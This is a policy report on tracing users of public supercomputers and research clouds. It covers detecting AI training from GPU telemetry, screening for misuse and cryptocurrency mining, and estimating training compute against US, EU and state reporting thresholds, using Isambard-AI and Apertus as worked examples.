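The need to trace users remains largely the same, but *Preliminary findings and recommendations from the Token Trust and Traceability Working Group* (2025) argues that the policies and processes need restructuring. The group later scored the risks by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated out of five. *Results from the Token Usage Risk Assessment* (Doidge, 2026) gives gaps in the logs a 6 and job submission by privileged users a 12. These scores are the members' judgements, not measured rates. At a group meeting in August 2026, one member said they expected user certificates to disappear within a few years.

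### Gateways, service accounts and shared models

A science gateway is a website that lets researchers use a supercomputer without logging in to it. A biologist might upload a set of gene sequences and collect the results the next day. Many gateways run all their users' jobs under one community account, so Slurm's records show the gateway's name on every job. Only the gateway operator can identify the user responsible, and only if it saved the supercomputer's job number next to the user's name. If the gateway lets anyone register with an e-mail address, the operator may have only that address to identify the user.

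EGI says its policy for such portals sets conditions for four classes of them. The principle, according to the workshop notes, is that security requirements depend on whether users run "canned work" or have "complete freedom". An attacker can do little with a gateway that only compares gene sequences, but one that accepts users' own programs is almost as open as a login node and needs equally good records. A gateway with one fixed program would probably also fall outside the Commerce proposal, because its users cannot run software of their choice.

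A service account belongs to a program rather than a person. A telescope's software might use one to submit an analysis job every night. The job may start with nobody present, so the useful name to record is that of the person responsible for the account. The site needs to update that name when the person leaves and, if several people can change the program, log who changed it.

Jobs run from notebooks, which let researchers write and run code in a web browser, can still be linked to a named user. On Isambard-AI, opening a notebook triggers the same login and membership checks as SSH. The notebook service then checks the user's access token and starts a separate session on a compute node. Alam and colleagues tested this with 45 trainees at once. A notebook service that ran everybody's code under one account would have the same weakness as a gateway.

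Requests to an inference service, which keeps an AI model running and answers many people, are harder to trace to a person. Slurm records only one long job under the operator's account. If a user asks the model for help with an attack, only the service's own request log can connect that request to the user. A project member could also start such a service as an ordinary job and share it with colleagues, and the site's job records would show only that member.

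### Who can name the user

The table compares these routes with what the Commerce proposal would require of a commercial cloud.

| Access route | Who can name the user | From which log | How fast | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, SSH or notebook | BriCS, with the home institution | Job or session record, then Waldur | No published test | No published period |
| Grid, direct submission | Site | Site's login and job logs | Depends on the site | Long 90 days by WLCG policy, moving to 180 or more |
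| Grid, pilot job | Collaboration | Site's pilot log, then the collaboration's job log | About two hours for ALICE in 2016; not at all in a 2019 exercise | Forever at ALICE and weeks at LHCb in 2016 |
| Science gateway with a community account | Gateway operator | Gateway's own job log | Depends on the operator | Depends on the operator |
| Service account | Team that owns the account | Account register and change log | Depends on the team | Depends on the team |
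| Inference service | Service operator | Request log | Depends on the operator | Depends on the operator |
| Commercial cloud under the proposal | Provider, for the customer | Identity records and access addresses | No set time for naming a user | Two years after the account closes or is last used |

The proposal's two-year retention period applies mainly to evidence of who the customer is, while the grid policies' 90 or 180 days apply to logs of what happened on the machines. A cloud provider could keep every identity record the proposal requires and still not know which of a corporate customer's employees started a job. Isambard-AI's personal accounts identify users more precisely.

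For pilot jobs, the two-year rule could miss the most important record, the log that connects each job to its user. If the collaboration counted as the customer, the site would have to keep evidence about the collaboration, and the two years would not begin while the collaboration's account remained in use. That evidence would not have to name any physicist. A rule meant to trace individual users would have to cover the log and bind the collaboration or gateway operator that holds it.

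A log that links jobs to user codes can be much smaller than a full set of system logs. Crooks warns that logs take up space, that too much data "looks like noise" and that privacy law requires care over what sites store and for how long. An investigator could work out whom to ask about from a job number, a user code and the start and stop times, provided the collaboration or gateway kept the list matching codes to names.

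## What usage records reveal about a workload

A site that knows who started a job still has to find out what the job is doing. It can learn this from its machines' records and the user's own files. Staff collect most of the machine records for accounting, repairs and planning, so these records are an imperfect basis for screening.

### Four layers of record

Suppose the biologist from the earlier example trains the enzyme model on a university supercomputer. The scheduler's accounting log shows the user, project, nodes and hours. Hardware counters, circuits that count events such as completed instructions, show how hard the processors and memory worked. The GPUs also report their activity, temperature and power draw. Software tracking shows which program started and which libraries, or ready-made code, it loaded. The last source of information is the content itself, here the biologist's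 code, the protein sequences and the trained model.

The table gives the most that each layer can usually establish.

| Layer | Is it training a neural network? | What kind of model? | Does it match the approved project? | Is the purpose harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler accounting | A hint, from GPU hours | No | Only the people and hours | No |
| Hardware counters and GPU use | Usually | Sometimes, among known models | Only an obvious mismatch | Rarely |
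| Software tracking | Often, from the libraries | Sometimes | Often, for well-known programs | Only if the program has no accepted use |
| Code, data and models | Yes | Yes | Usually, with an expert reader | Sometimes, with knowledge of the project |

Public supercomputers routinely keep accounting records because they charge jobs to projects, and many also keep hardware records. The Max Planck Society's computing centre monitors every job on two systems with about 4,200 nodes, according to *MPCDF HPC Performance Monitoring System* (2019). Purdue University logs the power, memory and utilisation of every GPU on its cluster every ten seconds, according to Purdue RCAC's *Monitoring GPU Usage* page. *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026) reports that staff at Oak Ridge National Laboratory recorded over 100 measurements a second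 from each of 4,626 nodes on the Summit supercomputer throughout 2020.

Operators mainly want to know whether users are wasting computing resources. Purdue looks for users who request many GPU hours and leave the GPUs idle. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) classifies jobs by whether calculation or memory limits their speed, which helps staff place them on suitable hardware.

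A log of GPU hours can greatly overstate the computing a project did, because many jobs reserve GPUs and leave them idle. In *Monitoring and characterizing GPU Usage*, Weakley, Michael and colleagues studied 295,470 jobs that requested GPUs at Indiana University between 2020 and 2023, and found that 53 percent never used them. This matters for any rule based on the size of a training run.

Software tracking is less complete, and sites do not normally read the content of users' files at all.

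### How Open XDMoD gathers job data

XDMoD is the main tool for combining these records across American research computing. The University at Buffalo began developing it in 2010 with NSF money, to give the agency an independent view of XSEDE, the programme that preceded ACCESS. An open-source version, Open XDMoD, followed in late 2013. *Analysis of XDMoD/SUPReMM Data Using Machine Learning Techniques* (Gallo, White and colleagues, 2015) reports that more than 60 institutions had installed it by 2015.

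The NSF version of XDMoD takes accounting records from a central database, project details from the allocation system, and hardware measurements from a program called TACC_Stats. TACC_Stats runs on every node and takes readings when a job starts, every ten minutes while it runs, and when it ends. Where a site also runs a software tracker, XDMoD can add the name of the program each job ran. Staff can then sort jobs by field of science, institution or principal investigator.

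XDMoD comes close to what a misuse screener would need because it puts the approved project and the measured job in one system. But it can only show the data each site sends. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (2018) reports that three production systems, Bridges, Jetstream and Wrangler, did not yet supply job performance data. Jetstream was a research cloud, the kind of system most likely to fall under the Commerce proposal.

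The volume of data is also a burden. *Workload Analysis of Blue Waters* (2017) reports that processing the records of one supercomputer, Blue Waters in Illinois, generated about 250 terabytes of data across 100 million files.

### Recognising AI training

Training a neural network produces a repeating pattern of power and memory use in the hardware records. Each training step runs data forward through the network, works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change, and then updates the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Inference, the use of a finished model, lacks this pattern because it needs only the forward pass.

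*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) was an early public test of whether such records could also identify the type of neural network. The researchers released GPU measurements from 3,430 labelled jobs covering 26 network designs. They took one minute of data from each GPU, trained simple classifiers on 80 percent of the samples and tested them on the rest. Accuracy ranged from 67 to 93 percent. Most methods did worst on the first minute of a job, possibly because loading data looks much the same whatever the network.

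The classifiers were good at telling 26 neural network designs apart, but every job in the challenge was already known to be training one of them. The classifiers had no "other" category, so they would have labelled a weather simulation as a neural network. The wider MIT collection has more than two million job traces, and *Advancing AI Challenges for the United States Department of the Air Force* (2025) describes it as still among the most detailed open datasets of its kind.

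A more recent paper, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026), examines how to tell whether a GPU is training a model, which is the first thing a regulator would ask. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, including training, inference, scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. Once a second, they read nine standard measurements, such as power, temperature and memory use, which any recent Nvidia GPU provides without slowing the job. Their classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees.

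The classifier was right 98.2 percent of the time, catching 98.9 percent of training and wrongly flagging 3.06 percent of other work. It needed data on how usage changed over time. In a separate test of 286 inference and other non-training set-ups, 35 percent had the same ratio of calculation to memory traffic as training, so a rule based on that ratio alone could not have told them apart from training.

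To test unfamiliar work, Rahman and Tajdari also left each ordinary workload out of the training data in turn. Average accuracy on the omitted workloads was 97.6 percent. When they left out all runs on one GPU model, accuracy on ordinary jobs stayed above 99 percent. A site could therefore probably use a classifier built elsewhere, even on new hardware. But the experiments used at most eight GPUs in one machine and only 65 runs of scientific computing, while a national supercomputer runs thousands of different programs, often across many nodes.

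In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured electricity from outside the GPU by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier separated training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy on language models that were not in its training data. Both teams also tried disguising training as other work, and some disguises lowered detection considerably.

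A public site would gain little from using the probe for its own screening, because on a conventional supercomputer the site runs the operating system and users cannot easily falsify the GPU's own readings. The probe would be more useful to an outside inspector who did not trust the site.

These methods may also become less useful over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as their computing patterns converge. The distinction may also matter less to regulators if models gain more of their ability from heavy computing during use.

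### Comparing a job with its project

To check that a project is doing the work it described, staff need to know which programs it runs. File names don't always identify them, because users choose the names and many keep the compiler's default, "a.out". In Gallo and colleagues' data from Stampede, a supercomputer in Texas, 1.68 million jobs ran for more than a minute in 2014. The software tracker identified the program in 58 percent of these jobs. Another 14 percent had uninformative names, and 28 percent had no software record.

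Gallo and colleagues tried to use hardware measurements to identify which programs jobs were running. They trained a classifier on 100,000 identified jobs and tested it on another 100,000, drawn from 20 well-known programs. It identified the correct program for 97 percent of the test jobs. Among the unidentified jobs, however, it could confidently classify at most about 20 percent. Most of the jobs with uninformative names seem to have run custom programs unlike any in the training data.

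That drop is more relevant to screening than the 97 percent. A harmful project is more likely to run its own code than to run a standard chemistry package, so its jobs are more likely to be among those the classifier could not categorize.

Another approach is to examine the program file. Jakobsche and Ciorba (2024), in *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification*, used fuzzy hashes, short fingerprints that are similar for similar files, so a new version of a program can still match an old one. They collected 5,333 program files from 92 applications at the University of Basel and kept some applications out of the training data. The overall F1 score, which combines missed and false matches, was about 90 percent. The classifier recognised only 75 percent of files from the excluded applications as unknown and labelled the rest as familiar programs.

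Jakobsche and Ciorba propose comparing each program with those the user, research group or project normally runs. A sudden change could mean the project has drifted from its approved purpose or somebody has stolen the account. It could also mean a doctoral student has found better software, so the sensible response would be to ask the principal investigator.

*SIREN* (Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues, 2025) has since tested fuzzy hashing on LUMI, tracking 13,448 jobs from 12 volunteers over three months. The tool recorded each program's fingerprint, the compiler that built it and the libraries it loaded. It matched one unidentified program exactly to ICON, which had already been identified from other files, and the loaded libraries confirmed that the program was for climate and weather simulation. A site could compare that finding with the project's application for computing time.

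AI work is harder to recognise this way because much of it runs in Python, so the program file is just the Python interpreter, whether the job is a beginner's exercise or a large language model. SIREN partly solves this by listing the Python packages that a job imports. A package for training neural networks would be strong evidence of AI work, and one for reading protein sequences would suggest biology. But SIREN cannot inspect the inside of containers, a common way to package AI software, or track programs with all their libraries built in.

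Indiana University has come closest to using the project application itself. Weakley and colleagues combined project descriptions from the allocation process with software records to separate deep learning from simulation. They wanted to compare how efficiently each used the GPUs, but staff could use the same combined records to see that a project approved for fluid dynamics had begun training language models. This would not help with the biologist, whose application and jobs would both indicate machine learning on proteins.

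### Detecting cryptocurrency mining

Research computing staff have studied cryptocurrency mining more than any other form of misuse. It suits automatic detection because miners repeat a few known algorithms that almost no research project has a reason to run.

In *Taxonomist*, Ates, Tuncer and colleagues (2018) tested a way to identify programs from usage measurements on Volta, a 52-node supercomputer at Sandia National Laboratories. They ran 11 scientific test programs, five miners and a password cracker, and collected 721 measurements a second from every node. They also used records of 58,366 ordinary jobs that 28 people had run over six months. They trained a separate classifier to recognise each program, and the system labelled a job "unknown" if no classifier was confident. The F-score was above 95 percent.

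This test included real users' jobs, which makes it better than one with benchmarks alone. But Volta was small and had no GPUs, and the system identified jobs only after they had finished. An F-score also does not show how many ordinary jobs would have raised an alarm. If just 1 percent had, staff would have received about 580 false alerts in six months.

Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, looked for the core mining algorithms in processor counters, covering all the currencies mined by the ten largest mining pools. "HPC" here stands for hardware performance counters. Research clusters have the same kind of counters, but the study was not about them. Power measurements can cover more machines at once. *Catch Me If You Can* (2020) describes using one power sensor to identify the programs running on a whole rack of supercomputer nodes.

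In practice, staff may first find miners through simpler clues. *Crypto-Hotwire* (2021) describes a university that investigates when partner institutions or government agencies report suspicious connections, when its own network monitoring shows a machine contacting a mining pool, or when a machine behaves oddly. Staff then search for mining files, scheduled tasks and traces in the command history. Network monitoring works because miners usually have to communicate with a pool. It can miss a password cracker, which, as Ates and colleagues point out, can run without any internet connection.

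### How many alerts would staff have to read?

A classifier's accuracy figures are much less impressive when its target is rare. Suppose a public system runs a million jobs a year, of which ten are harmful. The figure of ten is an assumption, but a million is realistic, since Stampede ran more than that in 2014 and researchers analysed over 840,000 jobs from Summit's 2020 records.

No experiment described here has produced a classifier for harmful purpose. Suppose one existed that was as good as Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is at detecting training. It would catch 98.9 percent of harmful jobs and wrongly flag 3.06 percent of the others:

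- True alerts: 10 × 0.989 = 9.89
- False alerts: 999,990 × 0.0306 = about 30,600
- Alerts per true case: (30,600 + 9.89) ÷ 9.89 = about 3,095

Staff would read about 3,095 alerts for every harmful job they found. At ten minutes each, a year's alerts would take 5,100 hours, which is full-time work for about three people. Each of them would see a real case about three times a year, and after closing thousands of false alerts, they might well mistake it for another false alert.

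The false-positive rate matters far more than the detection rate. The next table keeps detection at 98.9 percent.

| False-positive rate | False alerts a year | Alerts per true case |
|---|---|---|
| 3.06% | 30,600 | 3,095 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1,012 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 102 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 11 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 2 |

For half the alerts to be genuine, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless job in 100,000. Few of the experiments above included enough jobs to measure a rate that low.

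The example also assumes that each job gets one classification. Rahman and Tajdari's main results are for 30-second windows, and a job that runs for a day contains 2,880 of them. At an error rate of 3.06 percent, a harmless day-long job would produce about 88 false results, so a site would need a rule for combining the window results into one result for the job. Grouping alerts by project would leave fewer items to review but would not identify the dangerous projects. If the million jobs were spread evenly over 1,000 projects, each project would have about 31 false alerts.

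A site can reduce the number of false alerts per true case by screening fewer jobs. Suppose staff used the applications to pick out 10,000 jobs in sensitive fields, and these included five of the ten harmful jobs. The same classifier would then produce about 63 alerts per true case. Staff could manage the resulting total of roughly 310 alerts a year, but the site would have no chance of finding the other five harmful jobs.

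### Why the type of computation seldom shows intent

The biologist's project shows why a classifier that detects harmful purpose would be difficult to build. Training the model on industrial enzymes and retraining it on sequences from a dangerous virus could use the same program, libraries and number of GPUs. If the sequences were of similar length, the GPUs would do almost the same arithmetic, and their power draw and memory use would give staff no reason to suspect anything.

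Even knowing the data would not settle the question, because a vaccine researcher may have a good reason to study that virus. Staff would also need to know what the project was for, who would receive the model and what precautions the team had taken. Similarly, the password cracker in Ates and colleagues' experiment is a sign of abuse in a chemistry project, but a computer security group might have approval to run it.

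Cryptocurrency mining is unusual because the type of computation is nearly always enough to tell whether a site allows it. Success at detecting miners is therefore weak evidence that similar methods could find dangerous biology or preparations for a cyberattack. Hardware records are better suited to narrower tasks, such as finding large training runs in projects whose descriptions never mentioned AI.

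### Who may open a user's files

Staff would often have to look at the code or data to resolve an alert. Administrators of a conventional supercomputer can open any file that the user has not encrypted, but the site's terms and the law determine whether they are allowed to. Many US government laboratories warn users at login that staff may monitor anything on the system. European sites also have to comply with data protection law.

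The university in *Crypto-Hotwire* opened files and command histories only after it became suspicious, and it searched for specific traces of cryptocurrency mining. This is much less intrusive than reading every project's data. As a further compromise, a site can use fuzzy hashes to compare programs without staff reading them.

A commercial cloud provider usually has less freedom to inspect customers' work. It typically promises in its contracts not to access or use their content except to run the service, deal with abuse or comply with the law. Customers may store trade secrets there, and some use encryption that prevents the provider from reading their data even while a program is running. Rahman and Tajdari note that inspecting proprietary information in shared clouds raises legal, operational and ethical objections. They present their method as a way to avoid these objections because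 it uses no code, training data or model weights.

Public operators have a stronger case for looking at users' files, because users have already described their work and often have to publish the results. But research files can include patient records, a company's confidential data or findings that a rival group would like to publish first. A site that searched them freely would probably drive away some of its most valuable projects.

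When a public programme gives researchers time on a commercial cloud, the programme has the project description but cannot access the files. The cloud company stores the files but may have promised not to read them. An alert about a project could therefore go unresolved unless the user had agreed in advance to let someone compare the files with the description.

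## Measuring and reporting large training runs

If a computing site has to report training runs by size, its staff must estimate how much computing went into each model. They can do this without judging what the model is for or opening anyone's files, and public sites already keep most of the records they would need.

### Reports under § 7.308

Most rules on large training runs apply to the developer of the model. Section 7.308 of the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would instead apply to the company or institution that supplies the computing. An American provider would have to report any transaction that results or could result in a foreign person training a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The text reproduced by AGORA gives no FLOP threshold and leaves the technical conditions to interpretive rules that the department would publish separately.

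The provider would have 15 days to report, starting when the transaction occurs or when the provider has "knowledge" of it. Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024) explains that knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not wait for proof. A run can also become reportable after it starts, if changes to the training give the provider reason to believe the model will meet the conditions. Foreign resellers would report to their American provider, which would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction.

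The report would repeat the customer's identity and payment details and add information about the training run:

- the estimated number of operations
- the expected start and completion dates
- the model of chip
- the developer's procedures for protecting the trained weights, the numbers that make up the finished model
- any security breaches in the past four years that exposed model weights or source code, or did other serious damage

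On a public system, the site operator knows which chip a training run uses and for how many hours, the allocating body has the planned dates, and only the research team can describe how it protects the model weights. Asking about weight protection makes little sense when an academic team intends to publish the weights.

It is unclear whose knowledge would count on a federated system, because the proposal has no rule for information that a separate allocator holds. A national allocator may have read that a team plans to train a 70-billion-parameter model, while the site sees only a project number and a request for GPUs. Sites in ACCESS review requests themselves, so they would find it harder to argue that they didn't know about a planned run.

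The duty covers only training by or for foreign persons, so a Swiss team using an American machine could trigger a report, but an American professor training the same model would not. A provider exempt from the identity checks would still have to report, because the exemption does not extend to § 7.308. But the section is dormant, since the instruction behind it came from the revoked Executive Order 14110.

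### The thresholds and their legal status

Executive Order 14110 set the best-known American reporting thresholds. It required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if they trained mainly on biological sequences. It also required organisations to report any computing cluster that was in one data centre, had fast internal networking and could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second. The cluster duty could have applied to a university, but Isambard-AI has only about a twentieth of the threshold speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) would have required these reports at regular intervals, but it has remained a proposal.

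Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, suggests that developers give notice when they commit the computing resources, days to two weeks before training starts. On a public machine, the allocator could often give earlier warning, because applicants must estimate their computing time before they receive any.

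California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. They require developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents, and place the heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither law requires a computing site to report a customer's training run. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required cluster operators to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

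| Rule | Threshold | Who has the duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| § 7.308 | Left to later rules | Computing provider | Dormant proposal |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological models; clusters at 10²⁰ operations a second | Developer or cluster owner | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP | Developer | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
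| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | Developer | The same |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Developer | In effect since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Developer | Signed in December 2025, due to start in January 2027 |

Jurisdictions treat universities differently. New York's legislature excluded accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research from the bill it passed in June 2025. California does not exempt universities by name, and some large universities have revenues above $500 million. The EU exempts models developed solely for scientific research, but a university that releases a model for anyone to use, including companies, probably cannot rely on that exemption.

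*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) rejects thresholds of this kind. It calls the 10²⁶ figure arbitrary and points out that the computing needed to reach a given performance tends to fall quickly as methods improve. Erben and colleagues accept that the link between computing and capability is imperfect, but still consider training compute the best available measure before a model is deployed, partly because outsiders can check it without access to the model. This is a practical advantage for a public site, which already has a record of the computing hours used but would need an expert panel to assess capabilities.

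### Converting GPU hours into FLOP

In July 2025, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how developers should count. The annex by the European Commission (2025) gives this formula for estimating the total from hardware use:

FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could theoretically perform each second. Utilisation is the share of that speed a training run achieves. It is always below 100 percent because chips wait for data, for each other and for earlier steps to finish.

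The Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP a second, close to 10¹⁵, for Nvidia's H100. This is the chip's speed with 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which applies only when half the numbers in each small block are zero, so a site that used it by mistake could double its estimate. The GH200 chips in Isambard-AI and Alps have the same 16-bit peak.

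At 40 percent utilisation, one H100-class chip performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. The next table applies that rate to several British awards, assuming each went entirely into training one model on these chips.

| Use | GPU hours | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway award | 10,000 | 1.4 × 10²² |
| Smallest open access award | 50,000 | 7.1 × 10²² |
| Round figure for comparison | 1 million | 1.4 × 10²⁴ |
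| Largest open access award | 1.4 million | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| Entire 2026 open access call | 8 million | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 47.7 million | 6.8 × 10²⁵ |

A Gateway project is therefore well below every general threshold. Reaching 10²³ operations would take about 70,000 GPU hours, which many of the larger academic awards provide. Reaching 10²⁵ would take about 7 million GPU hours, or most of what the British call offers.

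If all 5,448 chips in Isambard-AI trained one model, they would reach the European general-purpose threshold of 10²³ FLOP in about 13 hours and 10²⁵ FLOP in about 54 days. They would need about 540 days to reach the American state thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP. No public allocator is likely to give one team the whole machine for that long, so training runs there are unlikely to reach those thresholds.

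The revoked threshold for biological models would also have been easy to reach. At the same rate, a protein model with an award of 100,000 GPU hours would have reached it, although the enzyme project described earlier, with a few thousand GPU hours, would have stayed below it.

### Checking the estimate against Apertus

Apertus is a family of open language models built by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which runs the public supercomputer Alps. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) calls Apertus the first achievement of its kind in academia at the scale of 70 billion parameters (the values a model learns). The developers published enough detail to test the formula.

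According to *Apertus* (2025), the developers trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. The main run used about 6 million GPU hours. The developers estimated the total computation by adding up the operations in each part of the network.

A simpler method is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six, because for each token the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to learn from the error.

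| Method | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' detailed estimate | Operations in each part of the network | 6.74 × 10²⁴ |
| Parameter formula | 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Hardware formula | 6 million GPU hours at 40 percent utilisation | 8.5 × 10²⁴ |

The hardware formula gives a figure 27 percent above the developers' estimate, because actual utilisation was about 32 percent. This is a good result for a method that needs only the accounting log and one assumption. The Commission allows developers an error of 30 percent of their reported figure, and this estimate would be within that limit. All three methods put the model between the two EU thresholds.

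The same assumption of 40 percent utilisation works badly for the next version. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes continued training of the larger model on about 2 trillion more tokens, including images and audio. The main stages took 1.5 million GPU hours, which would be 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 percent utilisation, but the parameter formula gives only 8.4 × 10²³. Measured utilisation in those stages was 20 to 33 percent, and starting jobs, saving progress and stalls before failures reduced the effective rate by roughly another 30 percent.

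The gap is even larger if a site counts all the hours it allocated. The project received 9 million GPU hours over its lifetime, and the logged training runs for both model sizes used about 2 million. The rest went to fine-tuning, evaluation, experiments and other work. If CSCS had applied the formula to the full allocation, it would have calculated 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly concluded that the project had trained a model above the systemic-risk threshold.

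The Apertus developers disclosed far more about their training run than § 7.308 would require. They released the weights, training code, data recipes and intermediate versions, along with the chip type, GPU hours and the script they used to estimate FLOPs. For version 1.5 they also published a summary of the training data in the EU's format and a document on transparency and copyright. Xu and colleagues state that neither document is a claim that the project has met a legal obligation.

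An outside inspector would still want separate records from CSCS, because the published figures come from the project itself. The energy figures don't independently check the reported chip hours, because the developers calculated them from those hours, assuming 560 watts per chip. Metered electricity use would be better evidence.

CSCS could hardly have overlooked the run. The first version occupied 2,048 to 4,096 GPUs for months, and the centre's engineers helped fix its storage, network and driver problems and created a dedicated queue for large jobs. At this scale, staff normally know what a project is training because the project needs their help.

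### What the accounting log leaves out

Utilisation is the biggest source of error when a site estimates training compute. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 250,000 GPU hours for a language model and a total of 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, with utilisation averaging around 21 percent and falling to 8 percent in one stage. A site that assumed H100 chips at 40 percent utilisation would calculate 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP from the same GPU hours. That is about six times the reported total, and it is above the EU's threshold for general-purpose models, while the reported total is below it. The published figures imply a peak speed about a third of an H100's, so older chips probably explain part of the difference.

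A standard utilisation assumption can also be too low. *Thomson* (2026) applied the EU formula to its continued training of existing models. For the large model, using utilisation values measured on a smaller one gave a compute estimate about 2.2 times as high as assuming 30 percent throughout. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent as the typical range for language models. A site that knows only the hours should therefore report a range. For a million GPU hours on H100-class chips, that range would be 7 × 10²³ to 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

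The number format also affects the operation count, because the H100 can perform twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts every operation equally. Apertus's developers tried 8-bit training on their smaller model and processed tokens 26 percent faster, but switched back after the training became unstable. An ordinary accounting log would show the same GPU hours before and after the switch.

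Failed runs create a different problem, because the site charges for them but they may not count under the law. Under the Commission's guidelines, developers can leave out model evaluations and failed experiments whose results they discard, but they must include the computing used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples they throw away. A scheduler can't distinguish the computing that counts from the computing that doesn't. Apertus's developers left failures and downtime out of their published total of 6 million hours, so the site's total for the project should be higher.

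A site that hosts fine-tuning can't measure the computing used to train the original model elsewhere. If a team downloads a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train and adapts it with a Gateway award, the site can measure only 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. That may be enough, because someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider under EU law only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains.

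For the first Apertus model, a third of the original training compute would be about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1.6 million GPU hours at 40 percent utilisation. That is more than the largest British open access award. The continued training for version 1.5 used only about an eighth of the original compute, so an unrelated team doing the same work would probably not have become the provider. The original developers, however, would have to count both rounds towards the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The total would be roughly 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP before the later fine-tuning, which is still below the threshold.

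Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators compare the hardware and parameter estimates and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Public sites could supply the hardware estimate. But they would need to get the number of parameters and tokens from the research team, and a dishonest team could choose figures that matched the hardware hours.

### Adding up work across projects and sites

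Even at a single site, a training run is rarely a single job. Isambard-AI limits jobs to one day, so a 54-day run would need at least 54 of them. The logs for the larger Apertus 1.5 model contain 130 segments, one for each job that started or resumed training. An alarm based on the size of individual jobs would therefore miss the largest runs. The site has to add up the hours by project, which would have been easy on Alps for the first Apertus campaign because the campaign's main grant had one project number.

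Moving a run to another site is not difficult either. The team saves a checkpoint, which contains the model and everything else needed to resume training, and loads it on the next machine. A full checkpoint of the larger Apertus 1.5 model is about 1.2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second research network connection could transfer in about 16 minutes. Getting the software to work well at the new site might take a few weeks. The new site would have no record of the earlier training.

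Suppose a team wins 3 million GPU hours on each of three machines and uses them in turn to train one model. Each site would correctly estimate 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the systemic-risk threshold. The model's total would be 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold, but no single site's estimate would prompt a report.

Programmes with central accounting are better placed to notice a large training run spread across several machines. ACCESS staff, for example, could use their central usage database to add up one investigator's hours on different machines. They would first have to convert each machine's hours to a common unit, because the chips differ.

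UKRI makes most of the awards for the AI Research Resource's machines, so it can add up the hours it has granted to a team, but each site keeps the detailed job records. NAIRR's proposal system could also show how much time a project received, but when a project runs on Azure, Microsoft holds the usage data.

Large training runs are harder to measure on LUMI than on the other major systems, because its allocators record their awards separately. The operator can add up what a team uses on LUMI, but not what the same people use on a national computer or another EuroHPC machine.

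Grids have long had central accounting because collaborations need to show how much computing each country contributes. EGI gathers usage records from its centres and groups them by virtual organisation. The total for a physics collaboration with thousands of members would be of little use for finding one model. However, a run near any of these thresholds is unlikely to take place on a grid, because grid jobs are mostly small and independent, and training a large language model requires thousands of closely connected chips.

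Central accounting still records usage by project and person, but the thresholds apply to models. If two principal investigators train the same model in turn, the ACCESS database would show two moderate users. If one project trains twenty small models, the database would show one very large user whose combined hours look alarming. Only the developers can reliably say which jobs contributed to which model.

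### What larger public machines would change

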